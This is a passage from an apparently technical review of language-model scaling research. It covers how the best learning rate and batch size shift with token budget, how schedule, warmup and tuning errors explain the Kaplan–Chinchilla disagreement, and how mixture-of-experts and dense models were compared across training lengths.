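Researchers disagree about how the joint optimum moves. Shulgin and colleagues collected four published fits, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, from the company StepFun (whose rules go by the name StepLaw), from the diffusion study described in the previous section, and from Filatov and colleagues, who used the optimiser Scion. Converted to a 100-fold larger token budget, the fitted exponents give these changes:

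| Source of the rule | Best batch size | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shulgin and colleagues (theory) | × 10 | × 0.32 |
| Filatov and colleagues | × 7.9 | × 0.28 |
| DeepSeek | × 4.5 | × 0.56 |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | × 7.9 | × 1.6 |
| Diffusion study | × 44 | × 3.6 |
| StepLaw | × 14 | × 4.1 |

All six studies find that the batch size should grow with the token budget, but they differ on which way the learning rate should move. Part of the difference comes from study design. DeepSeek increased model size along with the budget, and larger models tend to need lower learning rates, so its figure combines the effects of model size and token budget.

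Shulgin and colleagues offer an explanation for the rising rates. Suppose that the best rate is proportional to b^κ K^(−λ), where K is the number of steps, so that larger batches raise it and longer runs lower it. If a study's best batch size grows as T^p, the number of steps grows as T^(1−p), and the best rate changes as T raised to the power

κp − λ(1 − p)

This exponent is positive when enough of the extra tokens go into larger batches instead of more steps. In this form, the physicists' fit has κ of about 0.33 and λ of about 0.10, so the rate rises whenever p is above roughly 0.23. Their p was 0.45.

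In Shulgin and colleagues' theory, the dependence on run length is much stronger. With a fixed momentum, the best rate can never rise. Their rule for tuned momentum has κ = ¼ and λ = ¾, which allows a rise only when p is above ¾. The diffusion study has p = 0.82, so the theory correctly predicts a rise, but with an exponent of about +0.07 instead of the fitted +0.28. StepLaw has p = 0.57, for which the theory predicts −0.18, but the fitted exponent is +0.31. Shulgin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for StepLaw. They are unsure whether the cause is the experiments' design, the theory's assumptions or a bound that is too loose.

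A team that changes the batch size along with the token budget can't yet rely on theory to predict whether the best learning rate will rise or fall. When the batch size is fixed, nearly all the evidence indicates that the learning rate should fall as the budget grows.

### Forecasts that missed

A forecast can also fail for a specific model. In the blog series *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lingle fitted rules for the best learning rate and batch size on small models, then compared their forecasts with a sweep at 4.7 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens. The forecast batch size was close to the one used in the sweep, but the forecast learning rate differed from the sweep's best value of 0.000244 by a factor of more than four. Lingle considered several causes, including a small stabilizing constant in Adam, how weight decay was coupled to the learning rate, and the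 type of normalization layer, but did not settle on one.

In a later post in the series, Lingle refitted the rules and found that they seemed to extrapolate best for an architecture similar to OLMo-1, an open language model. For that architecture, they forecast a best rate of about 0.0003 at the same model size and budget. A new sweep over ten rates again found 0.000244 to be the best, within one grid step of the forecast. The original miss remains unexplained, but the better result suggests that forecast quality depends on the architecture. This is a problem when comparing architectures, because a rule that works well for the baseline may set the wrong rate for the new design, or the reverse.

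Large developers rely on such forecasts anyway, because a sweep at full scale would take too much compute. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, needed a learning rate for a 10-trillion-token run at the Korean company Kakao, training a model with 155 billion parameters, of which each token uses 17 billion. They found the best rates for small models on much shorter runs, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of rate and budget, and extended it to the full budget. The small runs together used about 1/98 as much compute as the final run. They kept the batch size fixed, partly because the published rules for scaling it conflict.

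Their proxy runs stopped before any learning-rate decay, and they averaged the weights of successive checkpoints to imitate its effect. Ajroldi and colleagues' results suggest that the chosen rate would be too low without a correction of this kind. The final run trained stably at the forecast rate, so the choice was not disastrous, but a single run can't rule out that another rate would have been better. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls growing run length a major challenge for this kind of transfer. It adds that, as models grow, the best rate must settle quickly enough relative to the improvement in performance.

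### What a wrong learning rate costs

Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, connect the learning rate to the loss in one formula. They extend the convex theory that Schaipp and colleagues used, and estimate its constants from training runs. For a schedule that decays properly, the final loss is approximately

L = L∞ + q₁²/(Tη) + q₂²η

where η is the peak learning rate and T now counts steps, not tokens. L∞ is the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited training. The best peak rate is q₁/(q₂√T), which leaves a gap of 2q₁q₂/√T above L∞. If the peak rate is any fixed constant divided by √T, even a badly chosen one, the gap still shrinks as 1/√T. This gives a law in two dimensions, model size N and run length T:

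L(N, T) = L∞(N) + Q(N)/√T

η*(N, T) = η*(N_small, T_small) × √(T_small/T)

The best learning rate for a small model and short run is used to set the rate for a larger model and longer run. Bu and colleagues tested the law with 240 GPT-2 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps, on models of 100 million to 7 billion parameters. It fitted runs longer than about 2,500 steps well, and it extrapolated across an 80-fold range of run lengths and a 70-fold range of model sizes. However, these runs don't determine the exponent of ½ precisely, because exponents of 0.5 and 0.32 give rates that differ by a factor of only 2.2 over an 80-fold range, and Bu and colleagues tried only six values between 0.01 and 30 for the constant in front of 1/√T.

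The formula for L implies that using r times the best rate multiplies the gap between L and L∞ by (r + 1/r)/2. A rate that is wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction makes the gap 1.25 times as large, and one that is wrong by a factor of 10 makes it about 5 times as large.

Bjorck and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the formula. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates, with three random seeds. The highest rate was close to the best. Halving it raised the loss by 0.006 on average, and quartering it raised the loss by 0.027. The formula gives the same ratio between the two penalties, but larger values. When Bu and colleagues fitted their law to Hoffmann and colleagues' losses, the gap for models of about this size was roughly 0.10 nats at 100 billion tokens, so the formula predicts penalties of 0.026 and 0.117. The data and training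 setups differ, but the formula probably overstates by a large margin how much a poor learning rate raises the loss.

### When only one side is tuned

Even the smaller, measured penalties are large enough to distort a comparison. Suppose a team invents a method that has no effect. It tunes the method's learning rate at 100 billion tokens but runs the baseline with the rate from a published recipe for a run 100 times longer. By the 0.32 rule, that rate is about a quarter of the baseline's best. This raises the baseline's loss by about 0.027 nats, or roughly a quarter of its gap. Since the gap shrinks as 1/√T, the baseline would need about 1.6 times as many tokens, and so 1.6 times as much compute, to match the new method's loss. The team would report this as a compute multiplier of 1.6, although it would come entirely from the tuning.

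Giving both candidates the same learning rate doesn't solve the problem. In an invented example, two models are equally good when properly tuned, but model A's best rate is twice model B's, as with the two versions of the physicists' network. The team trains both models with a fixed batch size at B's best rate for the smallest budget, and keeps that rate as the budget grows. The table shows how far the loss is above L∞ according to Bu and colleagues' formula, scaled so that the best possible gap at the smallest budget is 1.

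| Token budget | Model A, shared rate | Model B, shared rate | Either model, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2× | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 4× | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 100× | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

B leads at the smallest budget, the two models tie when it doubles, and A leads from then on. This crossover, or reversal in ranking, comes entirely from the shared learning rate, which suits B's short runs and A's longer ones, so it is not evidence that A scales better. Both curves also have the wrong shape. At a fixed rate, B can never close more than half of its original gap, so its curve flattens, and fitting a scaling law to it would give too high an L∞.

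Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured how much tuning alone can speed up training, keeping the architecture the same throughout. They tuned a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens, first with a single value of each setting for the whole network and then with separate values for 13 types of component. The model with single values needed 2.3 times as much training to match the other. When they transferred both sets of values to a run with about 600 times more compute, the finer tuning still made training 1.32 times as fast. Both versions had been tuned, so an untuned baseline could be at a greater disadvantage.

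## Did the schedule cause the Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement?

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who wrote the Chinchilla paper, disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for the tokens. With ten times the compute, the model should then be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about one half, so model size and tokens should each grow about 3.2 times.

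The earlier law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. To test their own law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on over four times as many tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also compared the two laws directly at 10²¹ floating-point operations. The Kaplan law recommended 4.68 billion parameters and the Chinchilla law recommended 2.86 billion. The paper tested them with models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, which works out to about 35 and 60 billion training tokens. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Both runs used the same peak learning rate and the same tenfold decay, so the result is good evidence about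 model size but doesn't explain why the two laws differ.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the schedule contributed to the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had trained most of their models for 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens, on one long cosine schedule, and had used losses from partway through those runs. The experiments with overlong cosines showed that such losses are higher than a model would reach if its schedule ended at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training look worse than it was and contributed to the advice to spend extra compute on model size. They also noted that most of their own models had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the earlier study had fewer than 100 million.

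Kaplan and colleagues tested schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and found the choice "mostly irrelevant", provided that the schedule had a warmup, a final decay and a large enough learning rate summed over training. That test covered completed schedules, not runs stopped early. They also cautioned that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate, which they hadn't tried.

### How a schedule error can move the best size

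The best model size at a given budget depends only on the differences in loss between sizes. A schedule can therefore change the best size only if it affects the loss of some sizes more than others. If it raises the loss more for large models, the best size shifts towards smaller ones.

Near its lowest point, the valley of loss against model size is roughly a parabola in x = ln N:

L = L* + ½k(x − x*)²

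If the schedule's extra loss grows by s for each unit of x, the lowest point moves by −s/k. The three-term law gives a value for k. The research organisation Epoch AI refitted the law's constants to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists them as A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.817. With these constants and a budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice is a model of about 420 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, and k is close to 0.12.

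A model of twice or half the best size has a loss only 0.029 higher. If a schedule adds 0.01 to the loss for each doubling of model size, the chosen model will be about 11 per cent too small. The scaling exponent changes only if this error differs between small and large compute budgets. If the error grew from nothing to 11 per cent over a 2,000-fold range of compute, the exponent would fall by just 0.016.

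Larger mistakes in allocation waste a lot of compute. By the same constants, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, was more than three times too large for its compute. The best split between parameters and tokens would have reached the same loss with about 40 per cent less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general formula for the compute multiplier a developer gains by switching from the older allocation to Chinchilla's.

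### Rebuilding the older law

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the schedule explanation by reproducing the older result and then removing its suspected errors one at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The models followed the modern Llama design, but the batch size, warmup and decay at first matched those of Kaplan and colleagues. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each of 12 budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, and fitted a power law to the 12 sizes. They did this on two text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

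Their starting target was 0.88 rather than 0.73, because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their published exponent. They had trained nearly everything with batches of about half a million tokens, which is wasteful for small models. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small batch, dividing its actual compute by

1 + B/B_crit, where B_crit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8

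B is the batch size in tokens and L is the loss reached. The adjustment divides the compute by about 14 for a run that ended at a loss of 6, and by about 1.5 for a run that ended at 3. Compute shrinks the most for the runs that used the least, so the same range of model sizes covers a wider range of compute, and the exponent drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

These are the exponents that Porian and colleagues obtained:

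| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Matched cosine decay added | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction changes only the arithmetic, by counting the parameters in a language model's last layer. This layer turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so its parameter count is the model's width times the vocabulary size. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of N, and therefore out of C. In the smallest of the 16 models, which has a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432, the last layer holds 4.8 million of the 5.2 million parameters. Omitting it understates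 compute 16-fold for that model, but the error is only about 8 per cent for the largest. At the same nominal budget, tiny models therefore received far more real compute than large ones, which made them look like the best choice at small budgets and steepened the curve. Counting the layer lowered the exponent from 0.835 to 0.706.

### A warmup longer than the run

Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, which is about 1 per cent of a 131-billion-token run. But a 5-million-parameter model given 20 tokens per parameter would train on only about 100 million tokens. With the same warmup, its training would end with the learning rate at 6 per cent of the peak, after averaging 3 per cent of the peak.

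During a linear warmup, the sum of the learning rates grows with the square of the tokens seen, so doubling the tokens quadruples the total movement of the weights. At a small compute budget, a smaller model is therefore better, because it leaves enough compute to get through the warmup. Once the budget is large enough to finish the warmup, the best token count hardly needs to grow, and nearly all the extra compute goes into model size. Both effects raise the exponent relating optimal model size to compute.

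As a rough example, suppose the true optimum is always 15 tokens per parameter, as in the tuned runs on RefinedWeb. At 10¹⁷ operations, the best model then has 33 million parameters and sees 500 million tokens. If a long warmup forces the token count up to 1.57 billion, the same compute can train only 11 million parameters. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best model has 333 million parameters and sees 5 billion tokens, well past the warmup, so the warmup barely changes its size. Between these budgets, the warmup alone makes the best size grow as C^0.75 instead of C^0.5.

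Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one whose length in tokens equals the number of parameters. The best token count was then always at least five times the warmup, and the exponent fell from 0.706 to 0.602. They checked the rule by training a 108-million-parameter model on about 2.1 billion tokens with seven warmup lengths. The loss stayed between 3.528 and 3.546 for warmups from a quarter of the length set by the rule to eight times that length, and rose to 3.586 at 16 times, about the length in the older study.

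The rule probably doesn't hold at every peak learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* reports that the best runs of three model sizes, each trained for 128,000 steps, spent between 23 and 39 per cent of their steps on warmup. Those runs used high peak rates, which often looked worse or made training fail when the warmup was short. At low peak rates, little or no warmup was enough. The 3,000-step warmup did harm here because many of the small models' best runs would have ended before it finished, not because a long warmup is a mistake in itself.

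### Decay changed the loss more than the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues had tested the schedule's decay, and they were right that the older runs hardly decayed the learning rate. At the budgets in Porian and colleagues' study, the best number of training tokens was never more than about 10 billion. By then, a cosine schedule that ends at 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent.

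To correct this, Porian and colleagues trained a separate run for each combination of model size and budget, with a cosine schedule that reached 1 per cent of the peak learning rate exactly when the budget ran out. The exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571. If the laws before and after this change agree at the study's largest budget and are extrapolated to the compute that trained Chinchilla, 23,000 times more, their recommended model sizes differ by a factor of about 1.4. The full change in the exponent, from 0.835 in the reproduced law to 0.497 in the tuned one, gives a factor of about 30.

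Tuning closed the rest of the gap. With a fixed batch of half a million tokens, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues ran 642 small training runs to find good learning rates and batch sizes, then fitted rules for setting both according to model size. With these rules, the 5-million-parameter model used batches of about 41,000 tokens and a peak learning rate four times higher, and it trained for roughly 2,500 steps instead of 200. Small batches also required the optimiser to average the size of recent gradients over more steps. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.497, and the law's predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size.

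That last setup had no decay, so the step from 0.571 to 0.497 reflects both tuning and the removal of decay. Comparing 0.497 with the 0.602 from runs with a short warmup and almost no decay better isolates the effect of tuning. On this basis, the last layer accounts for 0.129 of the total change, warmup for 0.104 and tuning for 0.105, though these shares would differ somewhat if the corrections were made in another order. None of the fitted laws combines tuned settings with matched decay, so decay might still move the tuned exponent a little.

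The tuning could have biased the result toward Chinchilla's law, because Porian and colleagues chose their settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, about the ratio that law recommends. They used the training curves from the sweep to estimate the effect of tuning separately at each ratio, and the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. They also reintroduced the last-layer and warmup errors while keeping the tuned settings, and got an exponent of 0.717. This is close to the adjusted exponent of 0.73, which suggests that the batch-size adjustment had worked and that those two errors caused the remaining disagreement.

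Whether the schedule caused the disagreement depends on whether "schedule" includes warmup. Warmup is part of a schedule, and it mattered. But Hoffmann and colleagues varied only the decay in the runs they gave as evidence, and later researchers mostly took their claim to be about decay.

### The level of the loss

Decay had a much larger effect on the loss itself. Porian and colleagues compared the lowest loss at each budget under the different setups. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimiser each lowered it by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, but by very little at the largest. The benefit of matched decay instead grew with the budget. Matched decay also seemed to make the loss fall faster with compute.

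A team that only wants to know how large its model should be can therefore probably use constant-rate runs, at least at these scales. These runs also need less compute, because one run gives a loss at every budget it passes. The constant-rate experiments took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations each and the matched-cosine experiments 2.99 × 10²⁰. Skipping the decay is riskier for a team that wants to forecast the final loss or compare the losses of two architectures.

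Porian and colleagues also forecast loss by fitting a curve to the lowest losses of the tuned setup and extending it to about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that scale, a 901-million-parameter model trained on 14 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the forecast. The curve describes training without learning-rate decay, so it would overstate the loss of a run that ended with decay. Only the tuned setup gave a curve that extrapolated well. They take this as a sign that smooth trends depend on good settings at every scale.

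Two opposing trends might explain why decay lowers the loss so much but barely moves the best model size. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the drop in loss from decay was larger for larger models and also tended to grow with the number of training tokens. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on fewer tokens, so the two trends work against each other, and the drop could be almost the same for every model near the best size. Neither study was designed to test this, and the balance might not hold at larger budgets.

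Errors can also distort the estimated split of compute between model size and training tokens while barely changing the curve of loss against compute. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of the older setup, the long warmup and large batches made the losses too high, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made the compute too low. These errors happened to offset each other, so the curve almost matched the one from the tuned setup. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) shows a similar coincidence in its survey of published exponents. It lists a loss that falls as C^(−0.048) for both GPT-3's scaling fit and Hoffmann and colleagues' models, although the second figure comes from points read off a plot.

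The two studies' published loss exponents look much further apart, partly because the formulas differ. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law in which the loss falls towards zero, with an exponent of 0.057 in the version without the batch-size adjustment. In the Chinchilla law, only the part of the loss above a floor E falls, with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178 depending on the constants used. Pearce and Song generated losses from the Chinchilla law, then applied Kaplan's way of counting parameters and range of model sizes. When they fitted Kaplan's formula to these losses, they got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069.

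### The same answer from published numbers

Pearce and Song investigated the allocation dispute in 2024 as well, independently and mostly without training anything. They started from the Chinchilla law and asked what exponent a researcher would find after leaving the embedding parameters out of the count. (The embedding table and the last layer have the same shape, and many models share one set of parameters between them. Looking up a row in the table costs almost nothing, and the last layer's multiplication is what uses compute.) From the model sizes in the Chinchilla study they estimated that

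total parameters ≈ M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

where M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. Half of a model's parameters are embeddings when M is about 10 million, and the share is larger still in smaller models. Under this count the best size no longer follows an exact power law. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, matching the older study's range, and fitted a power law anyway. It had an exponent of 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original ones.

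They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Keeping the full count, they also varied the schedule:

| Learning rate and schedule | Exponent |
|---|---|
| One rate for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Best rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best rate, one cosine per model | 0.46 |
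| Best rate, six cosine lengths per model | 0.49 |

Switching from one cosine schedule per model, as in the Kaplan study, to several, as in the Chinchilla study, raised the exponent slightly, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall. Choosing the learning rate separately for each model had a larger effect than any change in decay, which agrees with Porian and colleagues.

Pearce and Song's models were tiny, however, and read only 16 tokens at a time. The largest used about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the smallest budget in the other study. Pearce and Song also didn't examine warmup, and they tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, which had already been corrected for the batch-size problem. The way they counted parameters can therefore seem to explain nearly all of the disagreement, while Porian and colleagues, starting from 0.88, needed two further corrections.

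### Larger budgets and later work

Both experiments were far smaller than the Chinchilla study, which used budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations and models of up to 16 billion parameters. Porian and colleagues note that scale reduces all three of the errors they found. The last layer becomes a negligible part of a large model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of a long run, and the loss depends less on exact settings. The effect of decay on the loss, however, grows with the budget, so their result that decay hardly matters for allocation is least certain at the budgets developers use to train their largest models.

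*Chimera* (2026) reports evidence for the tuning explanation from transformers that generate images. When every model size reused the learning rate that was best for a small proxy model, the fitted law favoured models that were too large and trained too briefly, as the 2020 law did. Adapting the settings to each model size removed the bias.

Papers that cite the dispute give different causes for it. The survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* lists operation counting, warmup and optimiser tuning, but leaves out decay. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, write that schedule tuning, batch size and compute accounting "largely explain" the gap. The experiments support this for warmup and the peak learning rate, but not for decay.

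Zhao and Ren add that part of the difference between small and large studies may not be an error. In their theory, the best allocation isn't an exact power law at finite budgets, so its exponent drifts as compute grows. They separate this drift from the bias caused by keeping training settings fixed. On the Chinchilla data, a pilot set of runs gave an exponent of 0.67, which their two corrections lowered to 0.56 and 0.53. Since the Chinchilla study matched its schedules to its budgets, a high exponent in a small study doesn't necessarily mean that the schedule was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen similar curvature in their frontier, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size of very large models.

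The 2020 law may also have been right to let the benefits of model size and data reinforce each other, as the formula in *Skaling* does. *Skaling* measured this effect directly and found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the three-term law allows. When extended to the largest compute budgets, *Skaling*'s formula and the three-term law recommended numbers of tokens per parameter that differed about 100-fold, and *Skaling*'s formula followed the measured ratios more closely. *Skaling* set the learning rate and batch size for every combination of model size and token budget in its own grid, so poor tuning probably didn't cause the difference.

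## Mixture-of-experts and dense models: a ranking that changed with training length

In 2022, a DeepMind team forecast that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, would lose their advantage over dense models at very large sizes. In 2024, a group in Warsaw concluded that the advantage grows with scale. The Warsaw group attributed the disagreement to training length, because the DeepMind team had trained every model in its main study on 130 billion tokens. However, the Warsaw group's own fitted constants don't support this explanation. Neither group reported a dense model beating a mixture-of-experts model at equal compute, so the dispute is about extrapolation.

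### How a mixture-of-experts model saves compute

In a dense transformer, every token passes through every parameter. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some or all of the feed-forward blocks, each with a set of alternative versions called experts. A small router sends each token to one or a few experts in the set.

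A token's active parameters are the ones it passes through. Their number, N_act, replaces N in the usual estimate of training compute, 6ND. Routing adds a small amount of compute. The total parameter count, N_tot, can be far larger than N_act. In a common design of width d, each layer has 4d² attention parameters and 8d² feed-forward parameters, or 12d² in total. With 64 experts in every layer and each token sent to one of them, the total per layer is 4d² + 64 × 8d² = 516d². The model has 43 times as many parameters but uses roughly the same compute per token. A count of operations leaves out the memory that the extra parameters take up and the time processors spend passing tokens between experts.

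### A forecast from runs of 130 billion tokens

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models. They added between 2 and 512 experts to each of six dense models, which had 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three routing methods. S-BASE learns a router and spreads tokens evenly across the experts, RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, and HASH assigns each token to an expert by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. Every run lasted 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens, on a cosine schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. The losses therefore came from finished runs, but models of every size were trained on the same number of tokens.

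Routing lowered the loss at every size they tried, though by less in larger models. According to the slopes they fitted for S-BASE, 64 experts reduce the loss by about 14 per cent at 15 million active parameters and by about 8 per cent at 1.3 billion. They described this trend with a formula in base-10 logarithms, where E is the number of experts:

log L = a log N_act + b log E + c log N_act log E + d

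The full version also limits the effect of experts when E is very small or very large. The benefit of adding experts depends on the slope b + c log N_act. Since b is negative and c is positive, the slope rises as the model grows and reaches zero when log N_act = −b/c. Beyond that size, the formula predicts that experts no longer help.

Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. They warned that these values depended heavily on the number of training tokens and expected them to rise with longer training. A 130-billion-token run would give a model with 85 billion active parameters only 1.5 tokens per parameter. It would give one with 937 billion only 0.14, and few developers would train a model that large so briefly.

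The cutoff is also very sensitive to the fitted constants. Clark and colleagues calculated that an error of 0.01 in b would lower the RL-R cutoff from 85 billion parameters to 9 billion. The formula for log N_act divides b by c, which is only about 0.01, so this error changes the cutoff by about a factor of ten. The S-BASE cutoff of 937 billion is similarly uncertain, since a straight line through its fitted slopes at the smallest and largest model sizes reaches zero at about 240 billion parameters.

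To check the RL-R forecast, they trained a model with about 7 billion active parameters and 64 experts. It clearly beat a dense model of the same size, which they took as evidence that b was unlikely to be off by as much as 0.01. However, they compared the models at 100 billion tokens, while the settings they list imply a run of about 210 billion. If the cosine schedule covered the whole run, they measured the losses about halfway through, when the learning rate was still high.

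They also measured how much an MoE's advantage depends on the test text by working out the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts was equivalent to a dense model with 370 million parameters on their own validation text, 284 million on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and 535 million on the Pile, a mixed collection of text.

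### The same models on three schedule lengths

In an appendix, Clark and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the number of training tokens. They trained versions of the smallest model, which has 15 million parameters, with 1, 64, 128 and 512 experts for 75,000 steps and for 1,000,000 steps, to compare with the 250,000-step runs. Each set had a cosine schedule that matched its length. They used only HASH routing, partly because they couldn't train many extra models.

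This table shows each set's learning rate at two token counts, calculated from the cosine formula without warmup and with the same peak and final rates as the main runs.

| Planned steps | Planned tokens | Learning rate at 39 billion tokens | Learning rate at 131 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 39 billion | 10% of peak | – |
| 250,000 | 131 billion | 81% of peak | 10% of peak |
| 1,000,000 | 524 billion | 99% of peak | 87% of peak |

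Clark and colleagues then calculated the expert-scaling coefficient b at intermediate points in all three sets. It changed during training, and at the same token count it differed greatly between sets that were at different points in their schedules. At 39 billion tokens, finished runs and snapshots from longer runs could therefore give different estimates of how much experts help. They didn't try to identify everything that affects b, but they advised matching as many variables as possible before comparing its values.

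Even the smallest model was still improving at 130 billion tokens. Training it on four times as many tokens lowered its loss by 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts. Longer training therefore favoured the MoE by only 0.02, the smallest difference they informally treated as meaningful. Given their fitted loss for this model, the extra gain strengthens b by about 0.002. If b changed by the same amount at every size, the HASH cutoff would rise by a factor of about 1.4. This rough estimate comes from one small model and one routing method, but it suggests that the cutoff would rise slowly with training length.

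Because none of the models had stopped improving, Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare models at a stated token count rather than discuss converged performance. They also found that, among dense models, the slope of loss against model size on logarithmic axes changed steadily during training. They took this as evidence against a formula from Kaplan and colleagues that adds a model-size term and a training-length term, reasoning that the slope should stay constant if the effect of size on the loss doesn't depend on training length. But the slope can change even if the formula is right, because calculating it involves dividing by the total loss, which falls during training. Their failure to fit the formula directly to their loss curves is stronger evidence against it.

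### Letting training length and expert size vary

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, changed two of the earlier study's assumptions by varying training length, from 16 to 130 billion tokens, and the size of the experts. In earlier models, each expert was usually as large as the feed-forward block it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues divided each expert into G smaller ones and sent each token to G of these, which left the number of active parameters unchanged. They call G the granularity.

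They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 3 million to 85 million active parameters. The MoE models had 64 times as many parameters in their feed-forward layers as the dense ones, which gave them 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters in total. Krajewski and colleagues fitted these formulas to the losses:

MoE: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58) / N_tot^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

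They then searched for the best combination of size, tokens and granularity at each compute budget. They estimated that the best MoE matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute at 10²⁰ operations, and more than 40 times as much at 10²⁵. The best token count rises with model size, from about 29 billion for a MoE with 1 billion active parameters to 138 billion for 7 billion and 941 billion for 70 billion. A fixed budget of 130 billion tokens is therefore about right for a MoE with 7 billion active parameters and too small for anything much larger.

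The published constants reproduce the 20-fold saving. For a budget of 1.93 × 10²⁰ operations, the best MoE has 16 small experts in place of each standard-size expert, and its predicted loss is about 2.47. To reach that loss, an MoE with standard-size experts would need about twice as much compute, and a dense model would need about 22 times as much. In these formulas, smaller experts therefore account for only a factor of about 2, and using an MoE at all accounts for the remaining factor of about 11.

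These savings are extrapolations, because the largest dense run in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The claim about 10²⁰ operations relies on a dense model with about 100 times more compute than that run. The study also used the same peak learning rate for every model and run length. The tuning experiments showed that the best rate usually falls as runs get longer, so a fixed rate could put one architecture at more of a disadvantage than the other.

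Smaller experts also increase routing time, which a comparison of loss per training token doesn't include. Krajewski and colleagues timed models with 7 million active parameters on the same type of GPU, training each on 66 billion tokens. A granularity of 8 gave the lowest loss for the time spent, because at 16 the extra routing time outweighed the improvement in loss.

### Testing the explanation

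Krajewski and colleagues attributed the earlier forecast to the fixed budget of 130 billion training tokens. They argued that MoE models need longer training to become competitive but improve faster after that. If models grow while the token count stays the same, both kinds eventually become severely undertrained, and the dense models perform better. They pointed to the data terms in their formulas, where the MoE term, 30.8/D^0.147, has a larger coefficient than the dense term, 26.7/D^0.127, but falls faster as the token count D increases.

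The two terms are equal when D^0.020 = 30.8/26.7, or at about 1,300 tokens. Rounding in the published exponents could put the crossing anywhere from about 900 to 1,900 tokens, still far below any real training run. D is measured in single tokens, since raw parameter and token counts reproduce the paper's predicted losses to within about 0.02. At 130 billion tokens, the MoE term is 0.72 and the dense term is 1.04, so this part of the loss is much lower for the MoE.

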